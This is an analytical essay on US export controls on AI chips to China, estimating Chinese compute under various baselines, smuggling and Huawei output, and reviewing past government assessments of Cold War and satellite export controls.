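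Relaxing the controls now would be a poor test of whether they caused Chinese chipmakers to switch to domestic equipment. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, quotes observers who say the switch to domestic chips is irreversible whatever the United States does. Beijing benefits if Washington believes this, but it may be true. Chinese chipmakers that have spent years adapting their production to Naura's machines might keep them even if American ones became freely available, whether they had always intended to switch or did so because of the controls.

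EUV machines may eventually provide a clearer answer, because the 2015 roadmap, written before the controls began, called for domestic machines before 2030. The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, at American request. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built one with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML models. ASML's chief executive said in late 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. If Chinese factories were using domestic EUV machines in volume well before 2030, that would be strong evidence that the controls had sped China up. If they reached that point only in the late 2030s, the controls might have slowed China down, or the roadmap might have been too optimistic.

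## Estimating China's computing capacity without the controls

China's access to chipmaking machines limits how much AI compute, or processing capacity, it can produce. Analysts can roughly count the chips that Chinese developers have. To estimate how much compute the controls denied those developers, they also need to make assumptions about what China would have bought and made without the controls.

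### Where Chinese developers get their compute

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese companies had access to 4.6 million H100e and would have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Of the 4.6 million, they rented about 1 million in foreign data centers. IFP attributed another fifth to smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

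| Source of compute | With controls, late 2026 | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | About 1 million H100e | Probably less, since companies could buy the chips |
| Smuggled into China | About 0.9 million | None |
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | About 2.7 million | More imports, unless Beijing limited them; Chinese output could be higher or lower |

Adding lost imports to China's current total would overstate its capacity without the controls, because Chinese companies smuggle and rent chips largely to replace the ones they cannot import. Suppose that without the controls China would have imported 3 million more H100e but smuggled and rented 1.5 million fewer. The controls then reduce its capacity by 1.5 million H100e.

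Even the current total is uncertain. In April 2026 a writer at ChinaTalk added up shipments, smuggling, Chinese production and foreign rentals and arrived at about 2.7 million H100e. A colleague, working separately, estimated how much computing Chinese chatbots, surveillance systems and other uses required, and arrived at 2.8 million. The close match depends on the second estimate's assumption that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. That estimate starts from a minimum requirement of 558,000 H100e, so assuming 10% would give 5.6 million and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million. The colleague considers both percentages possible.

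Smuggled chips are especially hard to count. The research group Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports said had left legal supply chains, and got almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. A count of 300,000 would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators had found 80% of all smuggled chips, and 3 million if they had found 10%. For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Its combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

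The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk later put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. These estimates overlap with Epoch AI's, but the three are not independent, because Epoch AI based its count of dealers on the CNAS method and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure. Trade records provide separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

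### Chips that China makes

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The computing power of Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even with the highest estimate for Huawei and the lowest for Nvidia.

The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that would support. Half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, 80,000 use newly smuggled memory, and 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms had bought more than 10 million stacks of the foreign memory before BIS restricted it in December 2024, and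 Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. His *China's AI Chip Deficit* combined the two companies' published plans with production forecasts and put Huawei's 2026 output at under 3% of Nvidia's, or about 5% if Huawei made twice as many chips as he expected. His high case for Huawei's 2025 production was 800,000 chips, four times the US government's estimate, and Epoch AI's central estimate for that year is now the same. Forecasts of Huawei's production have been too low, but Nvidia has grown so fast that the ratio has hardly changed. IFP estimates that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made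 in 2026. Much of that range comes from whether chips are compared at 4-bit or 8-bit precision.

All of these estimates are for China under the controls. Without the controls, Huawei might have made far more chips, because it could have used factories abroad. ITIF (2025) notes that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2019. TSMC also made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, for Huawei through a proxy company in breach of the controls. Heim, then at the American research organisation RAND, equates these to about 1 million H100s in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. If Huawei got that much from TSMC despite the controls, it could presumably have got more without them.

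But Huawei would also have had fewer customers. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. Without controls, Huawei might therefore have made better chips but had less demand for them.

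China's self-sufficiency rate does not help estimate how much computing capacity it would have without the controls. Morgan Stanley estimates that China met 42% of its own demand for AI chips in 2025 and will meet 70% by the end of the decade, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. Suppose China uses 100 units of compute and makes 42 of them. If it could import another 200, its self-sufficiency would fall to 14% even though its factories produced the same amount. Profits are no better a measure. Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* pointed to a 2,850% rise in Chinese chipmakers' profits in the first half of 2026, but a worldwide memory shortage was also raising prices at the time.

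### Chips that China would have bought

The simplest way to estimate lost imports is to assume that China would have kept its earlier share of the market. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of a world total of about 22 million. With 20% to 25% of the world total, China would have had 4.4 million to 5.5 million, so the controls would have denied it 2.4 million to 3.5 million.

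A more cautious baseline is the 15% of advanced AI chips that AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, attributed to China in 2024. At that share, China would have 3.3 million H100e without the controls, which means the controls denied it 1.3 million. This share is probably too low, because the controls were already in force in 2024. The higher share may be too high, because Nvidia's earlier revenue included chips for video games, and American technology companies have since greatly increased their spending. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest of these companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. McGuire attributes the low Chinese figure to a shortage of chips to buy. If he is right, current Chinese budgets are also a poor guide to what companies would spend without the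 controls.

Beijing might have limited chip imports even without American controls. It has in effect blocked the H200, and Hindustan Times reports that it did so to make companies use domestic chips. McGuire considered Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 a negotiating tactic. If Beijing had imposed similar limits without the controls, China's compute might not be much higher than it is.

The same uncertainty affects estimates of what licensed H200s add. McGuire calculated that 3 million of them in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could otherwise provide until 2028 or 2029. That is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the year. Even the 879,000 chips the Commerce Department approved would roughly match that output, if each performed like an H100. IFP argues that such imports would add to Chinese production rather than replace it,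 because Beijing would keep requiring companies to buy domestic chips. But Beijing used the same power over companies' purchases to keep out most of the licensed chips, so the licences have added much less than either calculation suggests.

Analysts need fewer assumptions to estimate the effect of one rule than of the controls as a whole. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* compares the November 2026 rule on rented chips with a scenario in which BIS left the earlier rules unchanged. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which developers need to train the most advanced models. Rented chips provide about a third of the compute in these clusters, or 1.2 million H100e. The model measures the rule's effect as the delay in China reaching a given amount of compute. By the end of 2028, that delay is slightly more than a month for each tenth of the rented compute that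 the rule stops. At that ratio, the rule would have to stop a little more than half of the rented compute to cause a six-month delay. The largest unknown is how much it will stop, which depends on licences, smuggling and how BIS interprets the exemption for recommendation systems.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much electricity the chips could use. Epoch estimated the number and type of chips from Huawei's sales, and checked the power estimate against the site's substation and backup generators.

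Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center at 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), 7% of Colossus 2's. According to Epoch AI, the largest data center in the world had about that much capacity in August 2024, so Huawei was two years behind. China has plenty of electricity, so power does not explain the difference. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Huawei's with the same power, and Huawei cannot make enough of its own. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, but Colossus 2 will also have grown by then.

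The comparison is between China and the United States, however, while the effect of the controls is the difference between China with them and China without them. McGuire's H200 scenario gives some idea of China without them. If four Chinese companies shared 3 million H200s equally and each put its chips in one place, each would have a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in December 2025. With that many chips, the 14-fold gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 might never have opened. But it could still have opened without the controls if Chinese companies had not found enough customers to pay for such sites.

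Horinger also understates what Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk calculates that sites in Malaysia and Indonesia with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, almost nine times Horinger's total. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese lab can gather enough chips to match an American one. By that standard, a rule that scattered China's chips among many small data centers would slow the country down without reducing its total compute.

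### From compute to models

In autumn 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models six or seven months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months. IFP's estimate is 6.5 months. In November the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on another index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the lag could grow to nine months.

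Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in compute would suggest. The United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. IFP calculated that this should put American models about 13 months ahead, twice the actual lead, according to Heffernan. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches similar numbers but calls the effect "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese labs also copy methods that American labs have already shown to work.

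Each step up in capability requires several times more compute than the last, so doublings are a better unit than totals. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, and if these are worth 13 months, each is worth 3.25:

Months of lead = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, which gives a lead of 13 months. If China had three times as much compute, the ratio would fall to 5.3 and the lead to about 7.8 months. A threefold reduction in Chinese compute therefore adds only about five months to the lead, and perhaps half of that if distillation continues. The formula is rough because it assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the lead and that both countries use the same share of their compute for training.

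A narrow gap is therefore weak evidence that the controls failed. Without them, Chinese labs could have had more chips as well as American models to learn from, and might have caught up. The labs also became better at using the chips they had, perhaps faster than they would have if chips had been plentiful. Stockpiles delayed the controls' effects further. Huawei used TSMC's dies and foreign memory for years after the rules should have cut off its supply, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large reserves of Nvidia's chips.

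A country's best model is also an incomplete measure of its AI. Heim compares chips to production lines. A company with a few lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't make many of them. A control could leave China's best model unchanged while reducing how many customers can use it or how many experiments researchers can run. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) adds that scarce compute forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for future sanctions. Heim predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. They did not on Epoch AI's index, but his argument that a match would prove little still holds.

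A wide gap is also weak evidence that the controls worked. Chinese labs have less money, and some would have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The controls may have contributed to this difference by making it harder for the two labs to attract customers and investors, but they cannot account for all of it.

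Events in late 2026 show how easy it is to credit the wrong cause. Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) missed its November target for releasing a new flagship model just as the rule on rented chips took effect. But existing data centres had until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, so the rule had hardly begun to reduce the supply of compute. A source told Reuters that better defences against distillation were partly to blame, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. American AI companies had put those defences in place themselves.

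The rule's own effect should come later. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, rents most of its compute abroad and expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all of that overseas compute. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that measures against distillation affect updates to existing models first, while limits on compute affect the training of new ones. The models of early 2027 would be a poor measure of the rule's effect because they would mostly result from training that began before it.

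### Three baselines for one observation

Suppose Chinese developers have 100 units of compute with the controls in force. American companies supplied 60, including smuggled and rented chips that they were still paid for, and Chinese companies made the other 40. Three analysts agree on these figures but disagree about what would have happened without the controls.

The first thinks China would have bought American chips freely and had 300 units. Another expects Beijing would have limited imports, leaving China with 140. The last believes the controls prompted so much investment in Chinese chips that China would have had only 90 units without the controls. Suppose also that a unit sells for $100 million, of which $60 million is profit, and that American companies cannot sell the lost units to anyone else.

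| | Free buying | Beijing limits imports | Controls provoke investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute without controls | 300 | 140 | 90 |
| American-made part | 280 | 100 | 70 |
| Chinese-made part | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Compute denied | 200 | 40 | −10 |
| Foregone sales | $22 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Lost profit | $13.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Lost profit per unit denied | $66 million | $60 million | No units denied |
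| Months added to the US lead | 5.2 | 1.6 | −0.5 |

If China has 100 units of compute, the controls could have denied it two-thirds of the compute it would otherwise have had, or they could have increased its total, depending on the baseline. The cost to American companies also depends on the baseline, ranging from $0.6 billion to $13.2 billion. The cost per unit denied is almost the same under the two higher baselines, because the one with more lost sales also has more denied compute. If China would have had only 90 units, American companies lost money and China gained compute, so a cost per unit denied is meaningless.

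The last row uses the formula for months of lead and ignores distillation. Each month costs about $2.6 billion under the highest baseline and about $1.5 billion under the middle one. If China would have bought freely, the controls look more effective, but each month of lead costs more because each further doubling requires withholding more chips than the one before.

Analysts will get the cost per unit badly wrong if they take the cost from one baseline and the effect from another. A critic who divided the $13.2 billion by 40 units denied would conclude that each cost $330 million. A supporter who divided the $2.4 billion by 200 units denied would get $12 million. Neither figure is possible under any of the three baselines.

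### A test for claims about cost and effect

The connection between cost and effect can be written as an equation. A is the compute that Chinese users get from American companies, and D is what they get from everyone else, mainly Chinese companies. As before, 0 stands for the world without controls and 1 for the world with them. The compute denied is (A0 + D0) − (A1 + D1), which can be rearranged:

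A0 − A1 = compute denied + (D1 − D0)

The supply that American companies lose to the controls equals the compute that China goes without plus the compute it gets from other suppliers instead. Under the highest baseline, for example, American companies lose 220 units, of which China goes without 200 and replaces 20 with extra Chinese units. Any two of these figures determine the third, so analysts who estimate two can test their estimates by checking whether they would accept the third.

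Industry critics often argue both that the controls cost American companies enormous sales and that China will become self-sufficient. ITIF, for instance, objected to restricting the H20 because Nvidia faced a $5.5 billion loss and because China would build its own chip industry faster. These claims are consistent if the controls caused the growth in Chinese chip production. In that case, American companies lose many sales, but China replaces most of those chips with its own, so the controls reduce its computing capacity only slightly.

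They are inconsistent if China would have replaced American chips just as quickly without the controls. A0 would then be small, and American companies would have had few sales to lose. Huang has argued that China already has enough compute to build the most advanced AI, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, but he has also valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. Both could be true if China has enough chips to train a few advanced models but not enough to serve all the customers who want to use them. In that case, the controls deny China a great deal of commercial compute.

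Critics can also avoid the contradiction by separating the short term from the long term. Suppose that, without the controls, Chinese customers would have bought 40 more units of American chips each year until 2029, and that Beijing would then have required them to buy Chinese ones. The controls cost $4 billion in sales each year until 2029 and nothing afterwards. The industry could claim those losses and still call self-sufficiency inevitable, but it could not also claim lost sales for the 2030s.

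Conversely, some supporters of the controls claim that they deny China a large amount of compute at negligible cost to American companies. If refusing to sell China 3 million H200s keeps that much compute from it, American companies lose those sales. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, the lost sales would be $75 billion.

The cost of the controls can still be small while Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. Supporters who cite that shortage to argue that the cost is low should count only the computing capacity denied to China while the shortage lasts.

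Controls on parts can also deny China a lot of compute for a small loss of sales, because they reduce what China makes as well as what it imports. D1 is then lower than D0, and China can lose more compute than American companies would have supplied. The clearest case is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that with another $40 billion worth of it, Huawei could make about 10 million more H100e in 2028. If controls block that memory, suppliers lose about $4,000 in sales for each H100e denied, compared with $25,000 if BIS stops the sale of an H100. The memory suppliers are mostly South Korean, so much of the cost falls outside the United States, and because memory is scarce, they can sell it to other customers.

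At the other extreme, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the restriction of April 2025, but their combined compute was only about 220,000 H100e. Stopping such sales costs Nvidia about $82,000 in revenue for each H100e denied, more than three times as much as stopping H100s. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the H20 has fast memory and is better at running models than its H100e figure implies. But it suggests that controls on memory and on the fastest chips deny more compute per dollar of lost sales than controls on weaker chips.

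### When powerful AI arrives

The relative importance of the short term and the long term depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to transform economies and armies. Anthropic thinks this may happen soon and that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in the controls and stopping distillation. If Anthropic is right about the timing, the compute that China lacks in 2027 matters far more than the chips it might make in 2035.

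Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s that year, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less certain, because China may by then have its own EUV machines and the United States may be short of electricity. If powerful AI comes only in the late 2030s, the main effect of today's controls could be that they led China to build its own chip industry.

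Suppose a control lengthens the American lead by eight months if powerful AI arrives before 2030, but shortens it by four months if powerful AI arrives later. If the probability of an early arrival is p, the expected gain is 8p − 4(1 − p) months, which is positive only if p is greater than one-third. Someone who puts p at 50% expects the control to add two months to the lead, while someone who puts it at 20% expects a loss of 1.6 months and should reject the control even if it costs nothing. They could disagree about the control even if they agreed on every chip that China has bought, made, rented or smuggled, and on what it would have had without the controls.

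## Government assessments, and what earlier controls on computers and satellites showed

BIS is better placed than outside analysts to estimate what a control costs, because it knows which sales it was asked to approve and which it refused. American law requires the government to consider the economic impact of export controls and to judge whether they work. But it seldom requires numbers, and it gives companies little chance to challenge the government's assessment in court. Two government-backed attempts to estimate costs looked at older controls on technology for the Soviet bloc and on satellites.

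### What the law asks for

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, allows the government to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as security or foreign policy requires. The government must also keep evaluating how the controls affect American leadership in science and manufacturing. The Act also states that controls work best when several countries apply them, and that U.S.-only controls are generally less effective if buyers can easily get the goods elsewhere.

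These are statements of policy, and the Act does not prescribe a method for applying them. "Full consideration" could mean an economic model with an explicit baseline or a conversation between two officials. The U.S. Congress had already used the phrase in the export control law of 1979.

That older law required more figures. If the United States controlled goods that its allies did not, the president had to estimate the economic impact on each affected industry, according to the U.S. Code. The U.S. Code (2014) still required a yearly estimate of how much illegal technology transfers added to American defence spending. Congress repealed both duties in 2018. Under the current U.S. Code, BIS's annual report must review how controls affect threats to security and American technological leadership, but it can do so without figures.

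The 2018 Act requires more of officials when they identify "emerging and foundational" technologies. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. They must also invite public comments. These questions are sensible because foreign progress largely determines what would happen without a control. However, the duty covers only technologies that officials identify through this process.

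For individual licences, the U.S. Code requires an assessment of how a proposed export would affect the American defence industry. BIS must refuse the licence if, for example, the sale would make an item scarcer for the Pentagon. The law does not require a similar assessment of how a refusal would affect the industry, although a company that loses foreign customers may close a production line or dismiss engineers on whom the Pentagon depends.

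### Rules without prior comment

Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule and consider public comments before adopting it, and anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. The 2018 Act exempts most of BIS's work from both the comment process and this court review, as the U.S. Code shows. The president must tell two congressional committees about planned changes and explain the reasons, but the Act does not require a cost estimate. BIS also hears appeals against its own licence refusals, as Steinfeld notes. Because BIS need not publish drafts, it is generally not subject to the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which makes agencies study the effect of draft rules on small businesses.

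BIS is still subject to some rulemaking requirements. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, directed agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of important rules, and its exception for military and foreign affairs did not cover exports of non-defence goods. But companies cannot sue to enforce the order. Federal paperwork law also requires agencies to estimate how long people will spend on forms, so BIS produced an estimate of 28.3 hours for the H200 rule.

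The public can comment on the November 2026 rule until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, so companies will have begun to bear the rule's costs before they can report them to BIS. Their comments could still be useful. The law firm expects key issues to include the computing threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centers. On both, BIS would be comparing two versions of a rule rather than estimating what would happen without one.

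Supporters of the exemption can argue that it lets BIS act quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before BIS restricted it, and a published draft would have given them more time to do so. Publication could also expose an informant who supplied evidence about a Chinese laboratory. And because officials cannot put a reliable monetary value on security, a court that demanded a full balance of costs and benefits might block worthwhile rules.

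BIS could still publish an analysis six months after a rule takes effect, when buyers can no longer stockpile, and it could count costs without estimating the dollar value of security. Seeking public comment before issuing a rule also helps researchers. Publishing a draft of the 2007 rule on goods for the Chinese military may have given buyers time to stock up, but Liu and colleagues later used the products that BIS dropped after the draft as their comparison group. When BIS issues a rule without a draft, researchers cannot see which products it nearly controlled.

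The Office of Technology Evaluation within BIS is the focal point for assessing whether export controls are effective, according to a presentation by Nelson and Botwin (2012), two Commerce Department officials, so the agency that writes the rules also assesses them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides an outside check, but some of its work has dealt with procedure, which doesn't show what the controls achieved or cost. In the 1980s, for example, it questioned whether an extra review by the Defense Department improved licensing decisions, as the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987) recounts. In 2005 it found that the system for arms exports had not fundamentally changed, a finding quoted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007).

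### The panel of 1987

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. American rules were usually stricter than those of the allies, and also required licences for many sales to friendly countries in case buyers passed the goods on to the Soviet Union. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, appointed a panel to assess this system. Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, chaired the panel, and its members included Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

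The panel hired consultants to estimate what the controls had cost the American economy in 1985.

| Component | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Sales to other Western countries | $5.9 billion |
| Sales to the Soviet bloc | $1.4 billion |
| Goods for which officials refused licences | $0.5 billion |
| Administrative costs | $0.5 billion |
| Reduced research spending | $0.5 billion |
| Profits on sales by foreign affiliates | $0.5 billion |
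| Total | $9.3 billion |

The baseline was a world in which every CoCom country ran the same control system. The $9.3 billion is therefore the cost of having different controls from allies, and the consultants did not have to estimate what would have happened without export controls. American companies would have gained by competing on equal terms whether the allies had tightened their rules to match Washington's or Washington had relaxed its own. The Soviet Union would have obtained less in the first case but might have obtained more in the second.

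The total adds lost revenue to lost profit, as many later estimates for chips do. If companies would have kept 20 cents of profit from each dollar of the $7.8 billion in lost sales and refused licences, they lost about $1.6 billion in profit on those sales. Administrative costs and affiliates' lost profits would bring the loss to $2.6 billion. Adding the research cuts would count the same loss twice if companies made those cuts because of the lost profit.

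The panel offered the $9.3 billion estimate only as a frame of reference. It declined to base its recommendations on the figure, partly because the estimate did not consider whether the controls worked or how they affected cooperation with allies. But the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported the whole amount as lost sales, along with 188,000 lost jobs.

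Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary who oversaw the controls, denounced the report and its authors. His colleague Stephen Bryen said that weaker controls would give the Soviets direct access to American technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). Bryen's argument was a fair reply to the panel's proposal to ease American rules, but it does not show that the cost estimate was wrong. Critics of the controls thought the estimate was too low, and *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* argued that the cumulative cost was far above $9.3 billion a year.

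In 1985 the Pentagon sponsored a study that estimated the benefits of export controls. Military and technical experts picked out 79 of about 2,000 licence applications, nearly all of them rejected, as involving important technology. They estimated that if the Soviet bloc had obtained and used these goods, the United States and its allies would have had to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence over 13 years. The National Academies panel objected that the experts had not checked whether the Soviets could get the same technology elsewhere, or were able to use it. The panel asked the Pentagon for the underlying data but received none.

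Supporters often quoted a much larger number. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, for example, cited a cost to Western defence budgets of $20 billion to $50 billion a year from Soviet technology gains. The panel found no support for this range in the text of the Pentagon study.

Dividing the Pentagon's estimate of benefits by the consultants' estimate of costs would be a mistake even if both were accurate, because they cover different parts of the system and use different baselines. The Pentagon's 79 cases were mainly proposed sales to the Soviet bloc, and the benefit came from refusing them. Most of the consultants' $9.3 billion in costs came from lost sales to friendly countries. Comparing the two would make the controls on sales to the Soviet bloc look far more expensive than they were.

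### Two changes of rule in one year

The panel's most convincing evidence on lost sales came from laboratory instruments. In April 1984 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for about half of the controlled types, which officials had restricted because they contained microprocessors. Eight months later it reimposed controls on many of the same instruments. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, the panel's analysts estimated that exports in the third quarter of 1984 were 7% higher than they would have been without the change in controls, and that exports in the third quarter of 1985 were 12% lower.

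Exports that rise when a rule is loosened and fall when it is tightened are better evidence of the rule's effect than a single fall, because an unrelated trend would have to reverse just when the rule did. But some of the early rise may have come from customers who had been waiting for the change. The exchange rate adjustment is also important because the dollar was strong in those years, and the estimates cover only short-run effects.

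Some of the panel's other findings do not depend on estimating what would have happened in the Soviet Union without the controls. In a sample of licence applications, 17% were for sales that did not need an individual licence. Officials processed them anyway because that was easier than sending them back. One company waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 instrument to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe, while a German competitor sold several similar ones to customers in the bloc. The government eventually approved the sale, so the delay imposed costs without keeping the instrument from the buyer.

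The panel also found that the government lacked basic data. The Commerce Department had approved about $26.1 billion in computer exports under individual licences, but the United States exported only $15 billion of computers in 1985. The licensing category included many products that merely contained a microprocessor, which trade statistics counted under other headings. The department also did not check how much of what it licensed was shipped. Such checks matter because approvals can far exceed sales, as they did when BIS licensed Nvidia's H200 chips.

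### American satellites after 1999

The change of policy was clearer for satellites. In 1996 the government moved commercial communications satellites from the State Department's arms export rules to the Commerce Department's looser ones. After a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, engineers from the US companies Loral and Hughes reviewed China's investigation and suggested other possible faults. The Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the true cause. Congress put satellites back under the State Department in March 1999. Manufacturers then needed approval at each stage of a sale, including marketing, even if the customer was an ally.

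In 2007 BIS conducted a compulsory survey of the space industry for a study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory. It wrote to 274 companies and business units, and 202 replied. They reported losing $2.35 billion in sales between 2003 and 2006 because of the arms-export rules, and spending an average of $49 million a year on compliance. The lost sales equaled about 1% of the industry's total revenue, but about 17% of its foreign sales.

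The government refused only about 1% of applications, and the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes the lost sales mainly to delays. Companies needed a technical assistance agreement before they could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Most of the lost sales seem to have been avoidable, since officials approved nearly all applications. However, companies may not have applied for sales they expected officials to refuse.

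The burden fell most heavily on small suppliers. Compliance cost the makers of simple components and materials about 6% to 8% of their foreign sales, compared with roughly 1% for companies that sold complete satellites, launches or services. The 1987 panel had similarly found that small companies were two and a half times as likely as large ones to have an application refused.

Critics of the satellite rules usually cite the fall in America's market share, but its size depends on what is counted.

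| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Those in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The second row exaggerates the decline because American companies had built large fleets of small satellites, such as Iridium and Globalstar, in the late 1990s. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are a better guide to competitiveness because each requires a large investment. The American share of these fell by 10 percentage points, six of them in 1999–2001, when some of the satellites launched had been ordered under the old rules.

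World revenue from making satellites stayed at about $10 billion a year on average, so a weak market cannot by itself explain the fall in the American share. If American companies had kept their 63% share, they would have earned about $6.4 billion a year in 2002–2006, instead of $4.2 billion. The survey suggests that the controls caused a smaller loss than this $2.2 billion shortfall. Companies reported losing an average of $588 million a year, about a quarter as much, and that figure covered all space products, not only satellites.

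The survey could understate the loss because it left out customers who never asked for an American offer. It could also overstate the loss. The 1987 panel had pointed out that customers rarely explain why they chose another supplier, and a sales team that lost to a French rival may prefer to blame American export controls. American space companies were losing customers for other reasons too. American rockets' share of the commercial launch market fell from 40% to 20%, which the Air Force study attributes mainly to price competition and the end of the satellite fleets.

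The effects of European subsidies are harder to separate from those of the controls. European governments invested directly in their commercial satellite makers, which introduced three new basic models in five years, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. Some of that money would have been spent anyway. But American companies told BIS that the European Space Agency had directed firms to find suppliers outside the United States and had paid for competing products, partly to avoid American rules. One European manufacturer redesigned a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing, without American parts. An estimate that excludes the whole effect of the subsidies may therefore understate the effect of the controls.

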